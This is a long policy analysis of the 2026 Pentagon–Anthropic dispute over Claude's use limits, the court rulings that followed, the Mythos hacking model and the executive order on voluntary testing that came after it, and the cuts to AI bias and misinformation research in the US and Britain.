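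In autumn 2025 the Pentagon planned to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The order appeared in a memo, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism" in responsible AI.

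Anthropic gave practical as well as moral reasons for its position. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet be trusted to run lethal weapons without human control, given the harm a mistake would do. He also argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways Congress had not foreseen when it wrote the existing laws, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough protection.

The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later testified that Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission if they needed an exception. A general would understandably object to that. Elected governments, not software companies, ought to decide how a country fights, and Amodei publicly agreed. He still thought a company could refuse to sell a product for a purpose it wasn't fit for,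 and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. It was odd to threaten both, since the label implies that Claude is dangerous and using the Act implies that it is indispensable.

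### How far did the "woke" charge matter?

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump announced online that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barring military contractors from doing any business with it.

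Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism", though he didn't use the word "woke". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with money and careers, and its donors have paid for much of the work on catastrophic risk. Safety advocates had hoped that talking about security would separate them from progressive politics, but the head of the American military was treating their intellectual background as left-wing ideology.

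Neither man complained about Claude's answers on race, sex or any other political subject, and neither mentioned the order against "woke AI". Anthropic's scores for even-handedness did not help the company, because the accusation had changed. Trump had used "woke" in July 2025 for models that, in his view, distort the truth, but in February 2026 he used it for a company that wanted a say in how its customers used a model.

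Michael made the formal case against Anthropic on different grounds in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press. The "woke" charge was therefore more a part of how Trump presented the decision than of its legal basis.

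The philosopher Michael Gregory gives the label more weight in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*. He argues that authoritarian governments often don't need to censor technology directly, because they can discredit its built-in protections. Once officials have called a safeguard ideological, they can present its removal as a correction. Companies, he says, are in a prisoner's dilemma in which all of them might prefer to keep their limits, but each fears that a rival will drop them and take the contract. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's announcement.

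The contracts fit Gregory's account fairly well. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reported that by May the Pentagon had agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But companies want large military contracts whatever the president calls the one that lost out, so it is hard to say how much the word "woke" contributed. Gregory also describes the disputed limits as safeguards built into the product, but Lin found that they existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the Pentagon used Claude.

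The dispute is also an imperfect test of attitudes to catastrophic risk. The limit on autonomous weapons overlaps with catastrophic risk, since Anthropic feared that an unreliable system would kill people by mistake, but the limit on surveillance is mostly about civil liberties. An official could object to both limits and still want to know whether a model can help someone make anthrax.

### The two court cases

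Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims in August. She held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process.

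Judge Lin cited Trump's use of "woke" and "Leftwing nut jobs", along with Hegseth's remarks about ideology, as evidence that the government had acted because of Anthropic's opinions. She also found little sign that officials really feared sabotage. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. On 4 March, two days after he wrote the memo, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

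But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Anthropic under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It found by two votes to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, formed the majority. At the May hearing, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

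Safety researchers have said much the same for years, and Trump's AI Action Plan had also acknowledged that people poorly understand frontier models. Anthropic had used a version of this argument to explain why Claude should not control weapons, and the judges considered it a reason to let the Pentagon remove Claude. But the argument applies equally to other companies' models. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the government's only objection.

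The case was still ongoing in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on 13 October. The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

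For now the court rulings conflict. Lin ruled against the government-wide ban and the boycott by military contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal that judgment. But the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case came from several sides of the earlier argument about AI and speech. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, joined a brief with the Institute for Progress. The Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had both warned about government pressure on the viewpoints in AI output, signed another. A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists filed a third.

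### Mythos

On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump's ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company offered Mythos only to selected organisations for defensive work, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies.

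The government was soon pursuing two policies at once. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes some officials phasing out the company's models while others tried to get agencies access to Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". Lin later asked why the government would want to work with a company it considered an intolerable security risk, and noted that the government's lawyers had offered no evidence to explain this.

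In early May, Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The White House was also considering an executive order on the review of new models. Platformer called this the revival of a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked. Platformer was right about their rhetoric but exaggerated the change in practice, because CAISI had continued the US AISI's testing under its new name. In 2026, senior officials treated that testing as more urgent, and more companies took part.

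### The order of June 2026

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called Trump. The Washington Times (2026) names Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents and OpenAI among the supporters.

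The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some in the industry wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump settled on 30 days and signed the order on 2 June. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that he had earlier said he worried the order would cause American companies to lose their lead over China. The reported objections were about delay and competition. The reasons given for the postponement did not include House Republicans' 2024 complaint that early access to models was a route to censorship.

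The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, sets up the process in steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA determines which models meet that threshold, after consulting other officials.
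3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether its model is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. In the same order, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Republicans had accused CISA of policing speech, but Trump still gave the agency a large part in defending government networks and a consulting role in deciding which models are covered.

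The order doesn't mention bias, misinformation, ideology or the opinions in model outputs. It also omits biological weapons and loss of control, so it covers only one of the dangers that safety advocates had raised. It doesn't name CAISI, although the commerce secretary takes part through the director of NIST. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new process to build on CAISI's existing tests, which also cover biological and chemical risks.

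The table compares the order with Biden's.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, by reporting | No |
| What the government receives | Information on training and security, and the developer's test results | Access to the model itself |
| Which models | Those above a threshold of computing power | Those the NSA director judges capable enough at hacking |
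| Dangers to test for | Biological weapons, hacking, influence on events, self-replication | Hacking |
| Bias | In the definition of red-teaming | Not mentioned |

Safety advocates welcomed the order, but Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation immediately asked Congress to make government review mandatory. Carson called the vulnerabilities exposed by AI a "massive wake-up call", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

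### Did advocates or Mythos change the policy?

One explanation is that advocates had made testing respectable on the right before anyone had heard of Mythos, so when a dangerous model arrived, officials could treat testing as national security work rather than a Democratic policy. Some evidence supports this view. CAISI was already testing models by agreement with two leading developers, and the Center for AI Safety reported that more than 60 Trump allies had signed a letter, led by the campaign group Humans First, urging the government to vet all AI models before release.

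The alternative explanation is that the administration changed its policy because of what Mythos could do, rather than because of safety groups' arguments. The New York Times, as the Center for AI Safety summarised it, attributed the change to Mythos's ability to speed up complex cyberattacks. The timing fits this explanation. Safety groups had been asking the administration for stronger testing since early 2025, but it showed no sign of preparing an order on testing until a few weeks after Mythos appeared.

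The contents of the order are better evidence than the timing. The Washington groups had put at least as much effort into warning about biological weapons as about hacking, and several had also raised loss of control. If their arguments had shaped the order, it should have covered at least one of these other dangers. Trump's officials wrote a process only for hacking, the danger they had just seen for themselves. They also gave the main decision to the NSA rather than CAISI, which advocates had worked to preserve.

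The letter from Trump's allies gives little support to the first explanation. The Center for AI Safety reported it in May, after Mythos had already changed the discussion. The signatories wanted all models vetted, but Trump cut the review period by two thirds and let companies decide whether to participate. When he had to choose between the signatories and the technology executives who called him, he mostly sided with the executives.

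Officials' ability to check the evidence also mattered. The warning about Mythos came from Anthropic, a company whose warnings Sacks had dismissed as fear-mongering and whose word the Pentagon said it could not trust. But the NSA could test the model itself, and the Center for AI Safety reported that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had shown similar abilities. Nobody can yet demonstrate to officials as convincingly that a model could escape human control, and demonstrating a working biological weapon would be the crime that the tests are meant to prevent. Advocates may therefore find it hard to repeat this success with other dangers.

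Officials had something to gain from cooperating with developers, as well as something to fear. A government with a month's head start on a powerful hacking model can repair its own networks, and its spies can look for weaknesses in other countries'. This motive applies much less to research on whether models deceive their operators, or to tests of what models know about biological viruses.

On this evidence, the administration acted when it did, and concentrated on hacking, because of Mythos. At most, the advocates can claim to have helped make voluntary testing an easy model to extend. By early 2026 the practice was familiar, companies had agreed to it, and Republicans had mostly stopped attacking it. The advocates' work may have contributed to that, though Trump's commerce secretary had his own reasons for keeping the tests.

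### Could the government block a model for its opinions?

While officials were still drafting the order, critics worried that Trump would use any licensing system for censorship. Platformer wrote that officials could refuse to approve a model whose answers they considered "woke", or hold up a release until the company did the administration some other favour. It compared this to the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, under Trump appointee Brendan Carr. Platformer thought the worry was partly justified, but gave no example of officials holding back a model because of its answers.

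House Republicans made this argument in 2024, with the parties reversed. Any Democrat who had found it far-fetched then had more reason to take it seriously in 2026, after Trump had signed an order on the political neutrality of chatbots and punished a developer he called "woke". Gregory concludes from the Anthropic case that stronger powers over AI companies do not necessarily protect the public, because an authoritarian government can use safety rules to make companies obey.

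The June order's one explicit safeguard is Section 3(c), which states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Trump probably included it to reassure companies worried about delay, but it also protects speech, because without a permit requirement the government cannot refuse a permit on political grounds. The order's subject also helps, because officials testing a model's hacking ability have no reason to ask it about immigration.

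These protections have limits. Section 3(c) prevents officials from using this order as their authority for a licensing system, but a later president or Congress could still create one. No clause prohibits testers from examining a model's political answers while they have access to it. The tests are classified, so outsiders cannot check what they cover. Under a standard clause at the end, a company cannot sue the government to enforce the order.

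Officials can also influence AI companies without a licensing system. In the spring, the White House cited security in opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, even though it had no general power to approve releases. The June order gives the government a role in choosing trusted partners. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous hacking tool, but officials could also use it to reward friendly companies. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic relied on procurement law and was unrelated to testing, so a ban on licensing would not have prevented it.

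The courts may offer more protection than the order does. In her ruling for Anthropic, Lin relied partly on a 2024 National Rifle Association case in which the Supreme Court held that officials can violate the First Amendment by putting pressure on a speaker's business relationships. The same principle would help a developer who could show that officials had delayed its model because of the developer's politics or the model's. That would be hard to prove if the officials cited security and kept their reasons secret. Few officials will announce their motives as openly as Trump and Hegseth did, and even with their posts in evidence, the Washington judges ruled for the Pentagon.

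A developer that suspects political interference can currently decline to take part in the tests. It would lose that option if Congress made review mandatory, as Steinhauser and Carson now want. Written limits on what testers may examine, which advocates left out of their 2025 proposals, would then matter more, as would a right to challenge a decision in court. Such limits would protect a conservative developer under a Democratic president as much as they would protect Anthropic under Trump.

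## What was lost when bias and misinformation were set aside?

Researchers who studied bias and misinformation lost funding in the United States and Britain in 2025. The Trump administration cancelled scores of grants on misinformation, and Britain's grant programme on AI bias ended within weeks of ministers telling Parliament that the programme was dealing with the subject. The governments made these decisions for their own reasons, but the researchers who lost funding worked on subjects that most Washington safety groups had chosen not to mention.

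### The objection to Britain's new institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected as soon as Kyle announced the AI Security Institute. Michael Birtwistle, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, accepted that protecting national security is an essential duty of government and praised quick action against criminals. But Say reports in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's work.

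Birtwistle argued that ministers had promised to tackle these harms through this institute and had not said who would do it instead. He cited the International AI Safety Report, which lists bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among the well-established harms of AI.

Birtwistle also thought that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and he cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain to The Independent. The scandals show that bias does serious damage, but they are weaker evidence that this institute should have dealt with it. The institute tests frontier models, so even under its old remit it probably would not have examined software like the Dutch tax authority's, which scored benefit claims. Birtwistle's prediction about public opinion is hard to judge. Americans did turn against parts of the AI industry in 2026, but often because of data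 centres.

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, raised a problem closer to the institute's own work. He told The Independent that if the government ignored what data developers use to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. The institute may not have been able to help much with this either. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained.

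Not every critic wanted the old remit back. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute welcomed signs that the British testers might examine military uses of frontier models. It feared the testers would do this superficially and approve systems that weren't ready, and it wanted testing kept separate from industry partnerships.

### Did other British programmes take up the bias work?

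Ministers told the UK Parliament in February 2025 that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge ended the next month. According to DSIT's own account of the results, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the department had paid four projects a little over £465,000 in total.

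The projects were worth having. In one, Coefficient Systems, a small company, asked language models to rank CVs that differed only in the applicants' names, 200 times for each of four jobs. The models showed racial and gender bias, and the groups they favoured depended on the job. One model tended to favour women for a human resources job and men for a senior software engineering job. It also favoured Black candidates for the first job and Asian candidates for the second.

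In another project, King's College London studied a model that hospitals were trying out to predict cardiac arrest. It worked less well for patients with short medical records, including younger people and emergency admissions, and women were underrepresented in its training data. The researchers redesigned the model to perform consistently whatever the length of the record. All four teams found some bias in the systems they examined.

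The government had also broken up its specialist team. On 22 January 2025, three weeks before Kyle's speech in Munich, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that other parts of government would absorb the unit's work. The timing suggests this was a separate reorganisation, not a consequence of the new focus on security. The unit had about 33 full-time staff in spring 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (Murray, 2025).

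It is hard to tell how many people still do that work. In *Innovation* (Murray, 2025), the minister said that the unit's work on responsible AI in the public sector had joined the Government Digital Service and that its assurance work had gone to the AI Opportunities Unit. A day later he told the same questioner that there was "no direct equivalence" between the old unit's functions and those of the Digital Service. He gave no staff numbers for any successor team.

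AI assurance, the other programme that ministers had named, did get more money. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) announced an £11 million fund, more than 20 times the size of the fairness challenge. But the fund is for dealing with the risks of "high-capability AI systems". OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes it similarly and does not mention bias. A project on bias in a powerful model might qualify, though neither description calls for one.

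For the rest, the roadmap relied mostly on private companies that check AI systems for customers. Some already test for bias. The British Standards Institution, for example, sells audits that use an international standard for measuring it. The quality of such services is uncertain, and the roadmap cited research suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measurements that could cause harm.

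By December 2025 ministers were pointing to existing law. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a question about bias in chatbots by listing data protection law, equality legislation and rules for particular industries. He described the fairness challenge in the past tense and named no successor. The equality and data protection regulators, which had both helped with the challenge, said their work on AI would continue.

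Ministers also kept mentioning the security institute when MPs asked about bias. In one answer on algorithmic bias, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister described the institute's work on safeguards as a complement to the fairness challenge. When an MP asked the minister Darren Jones about racial bias in AI for heart scans in January 2026, he named the "AI Safety Institute" in his reply, according to Westminster Brief's *Government Use of Technology*. The institute had dropped that name eleven months earlier, when Kyle said it would not focus on bias.

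Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026) reported that the government abolished the technology department in July 2026 and divided its responsibilities. Some research on responsible AI continued outside Whitehall. The research programme RAI UK (2026) gave 11 projects a total of almost £200,000 to help organisations use AI safely and fairly in places such as hospitals and schools.

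Ministers therefore kept their promise only in part. Discrimination by an AI system remains unlawful in Britain, and regulators can still act on it. But the dedicated grants ended and the specialist unit was broken up. The 2023 plan to test the most advanced models for bias seems to have lapsed, since none of these ministers named anyone who had taken it over.

### What stopped in the United States

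The American losses were larger and more abrupt. Misinformation research had not always been partisan. Indicator, a publication about online deception, counted 419 grants mentioning misinformation or disinformation that the National Science Foundation awarded between 2015 and 2024. The foundation awarded 174 of them during Trump's first term and 207 under Biden.

In April 2025 the foundation began cancelling grants. The first wave covered around 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). By mid-May the total had passed 1,400 grants and $1 billion, Myers (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*. Most of the grants concerned diversity and only scores dealt with online content, so misinformation research lost only part of the $1 billion.

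The foundation said it would no longer support work against misinformation that "could be used to infringe" on Americans' freedom of speech. Myers traced the campaign to an order on free speech that Trump signed on his first day in office. Like the House Judiciary Committee's investigations, it rested on the belief that officials had used universities to get posts taken down. None of the grant summaries that The New York Times reviewed called for censoring anything.

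One cancelled grant was for a tool to detect videos and photos fabricated by AI. Another was for a study of how to encourage social media users to check their sources. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer in Colorado, lost a grant for research on ways around internet censorship in China. He guessed that officials had seen the word "censorship" and assumed he was in favour of it.

The cuts also damaged what most people would call security work. Nextgov/FCW's list of cancelled projects includes election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems, and a scholarship programme for cybersecurity students. The Pentagon slashed a social science programme that had paid for a study of Russian propaganda before the invasion of Ukraine. The FBI closed its unit on foreign influence operations. Officials often treated a hostile state's propaganda as misinformation rather than an attack.

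A year later the government was again funding some of this research under a different heading. For example, NIST set up a task group on misinformation for intelligence analysts. Work on labelling synthetic content fared less well. Authenticating digital content was one of the original tasks of NIST's research consortium, but none of its six current groups focuses mainly on it. The clearest case of continued work on synthetic content is in Britain, where the criminal misuse team is looking for ways to stop people from using AI to make child sexual abuse images.

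Work on bias lost official encouragement. Genevieve Smith, who runs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, objected when NIST took "AI fairness" out of its research agreement and told scientists to reduce "ideological bias" instead. In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) cited her team's comparison of ChatGPT's responses to ten varieties of English, including Indian English and African American English. Responses to varieties other than standard American and British English were 9% worse for comprehension, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension.

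Deciding whether a chatbot is condescending takes some interpretation, but failing to understand a question is clearly a defect, whatever one's politics. That failure matters to someone who has to use a chatbot to claim a public benefit.

One NIST programme that grew out of this kind of work, ARIA, survived. NIST launched it in May 2024 to measure how AI systems affect people in realistic conditions. IAPP's *Assessing AI's risks and impacts* names Reva Schwartz, who was also NIST's principal investigator for AI bias, as ARIA's first leader. A task group in the renamed consortium is now developing tools for ARIA, though NIST's announcement doesn't mention discrimination among the risks the tools will cover.

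### A group renamed in 2023

Safety had begun to displace other concerns at NIST well before Trump returned. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Serena Oduro (2025) of Data & Society, which researches the social effects of technology, describes the November 2023 public workshop where NIST began planning the US AISI and its consortium. One of the working groups NIST proposed was to be called "Society and Technology".

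Oduro asked NIST to have every group consider bias and discrimination, because both arise in model testing, red-teaming and work on synthetic content. NIST did not do this, she writes, and the Society and Technology group became the "Safety & Security" group. She calls the change "an early harbinger of the battle" between AI safety and efforts to deal with harms to the public.

This happened under Biden, a year before the election, so pressure from Trump cannot explain it. NIST also remained interested in bias, as the consortium's first invitation and the 2024 guidance on generative AI show. Oduro complains that officials dealt with bias inadequately even when the president had ordered them to consider it. The name of one working group is weak evidence for that, but her account shows that people on the ethics side felt they were losing influence while both subjects were still official policy.

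### Did safety groups abandon the ethics side?

Oduro directs most of her anger at governments and technology companies and doesn't accuse the Washington safety groups of betrayal. Birtwistle, Dudfield and Smith also addressed their complaints to governments. They may not have expected much help from safety groups.

AI safety and AI ethics research were already far apart. Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and ethics researchers built their own conferences around fairness, accountability and the experience of affected communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped connections among more than 6,000 papers. It found that researchers mostly kept to their own field and that links between the two were fragile.

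Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways the camps can deal with each other: attack each other, ignore each other, work side by side on separate problems, or look for problems they share. When the Washington groups stayed silent about bias in 2025, they were mostly ignoring the other camp. Kyle's plan was to work side by side, with the institute handling security and other officials handling bias, but this requires money and staff on both sides.

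Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer to look for shared problems, and found several in a set of 3,555 papers. Britain's fairness challenge produced a good example when a team at the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a model that classifies financial news as good or bad treated poorer countries unfairly. The team found no significant gap between richer and poorer countries, but its bias test revealed a security flaw. Adding a strongly positive sentence or some large numbers could change the model's rating, and somebody could use that to mislead investors.

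These studies of papers can't show whether the political strategy of 2025 made relations between the fields worse, because they don't compare the fields before and after it. The camps could still act together against a common opponent. Safety groups joined the broad coalition against the state-law moratorium, and in 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon. Both efforts were defensive, and neither required the camps to agree on what government testers should look for.

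### The case for a narrow institute

People who defend the separation can argue that a government institute does better work when it has one job. The record of Britain's institute is impressive. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that it had about 100 staff and £360 million in funding, and watched its testers get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The institute was the only government body outside America with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings within six days of the model's announcement.

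It is much less clear that dropping bias from the AI Security Institute's remit made the difference, because its testers were already getting past every model's safeguards before the change. The institute's work is also still fairly broad. The New York Times lists the manipulation of human behaviour among the institute's main subjects, alongside hacking and weapons, and in 2026 the institute announced research with Microsoft on "societal resilience". CAISI also concentrates on security, but it was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, and funding probably explains more of the difference between the two bodies than focus does.

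Another defence is that other bodies should handle bias, and there is a good practical argument for this. Testing a chatbot for racial bias in ranking CVs doesn't require classified knowledge or early access to the model, whereas testing for weapons risks may require both. Equality law also already applies to the employers and hospitals that decide how to use these systems.

Governments' actions give little support to this part of the defence. Britain left the law in place but let the dedicated funding lapse. The US administration opposed any federal work on fairness it found, and Smith turned to state governments instead.

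Safety advocates' most important defence is that an institute with a broader remit might not have survived. Even the existing US AISI looked unlikely to survive in February 2025, when news broke of planned cuts at NIST and Fortune (2025) described the institute as "effectively done for". If its testers had been examining chatbots' political opinions, officials would have had another reason to close it. The cancelled grants make this plausible, since Wustrow may have lost his funding over a single word.

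We can't know how a broader institute would have fared in 2025. The planned cuts are poor evidence of whether the institute's subject matter made it a target, because they also covered the chip programme and, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), 74 postdoctoral researchers.

The argument from survival is even weaker for Britain, because the government that renamed the institute also funded it and was not threatening to abolish it. Ministers had some reason to avoid offending Washington, since the institute depends on American companies for access to their models. But they could still have funded bias research elsewhere, as they said they were doing, and the fairness challenge had cost less than half a million pounds.
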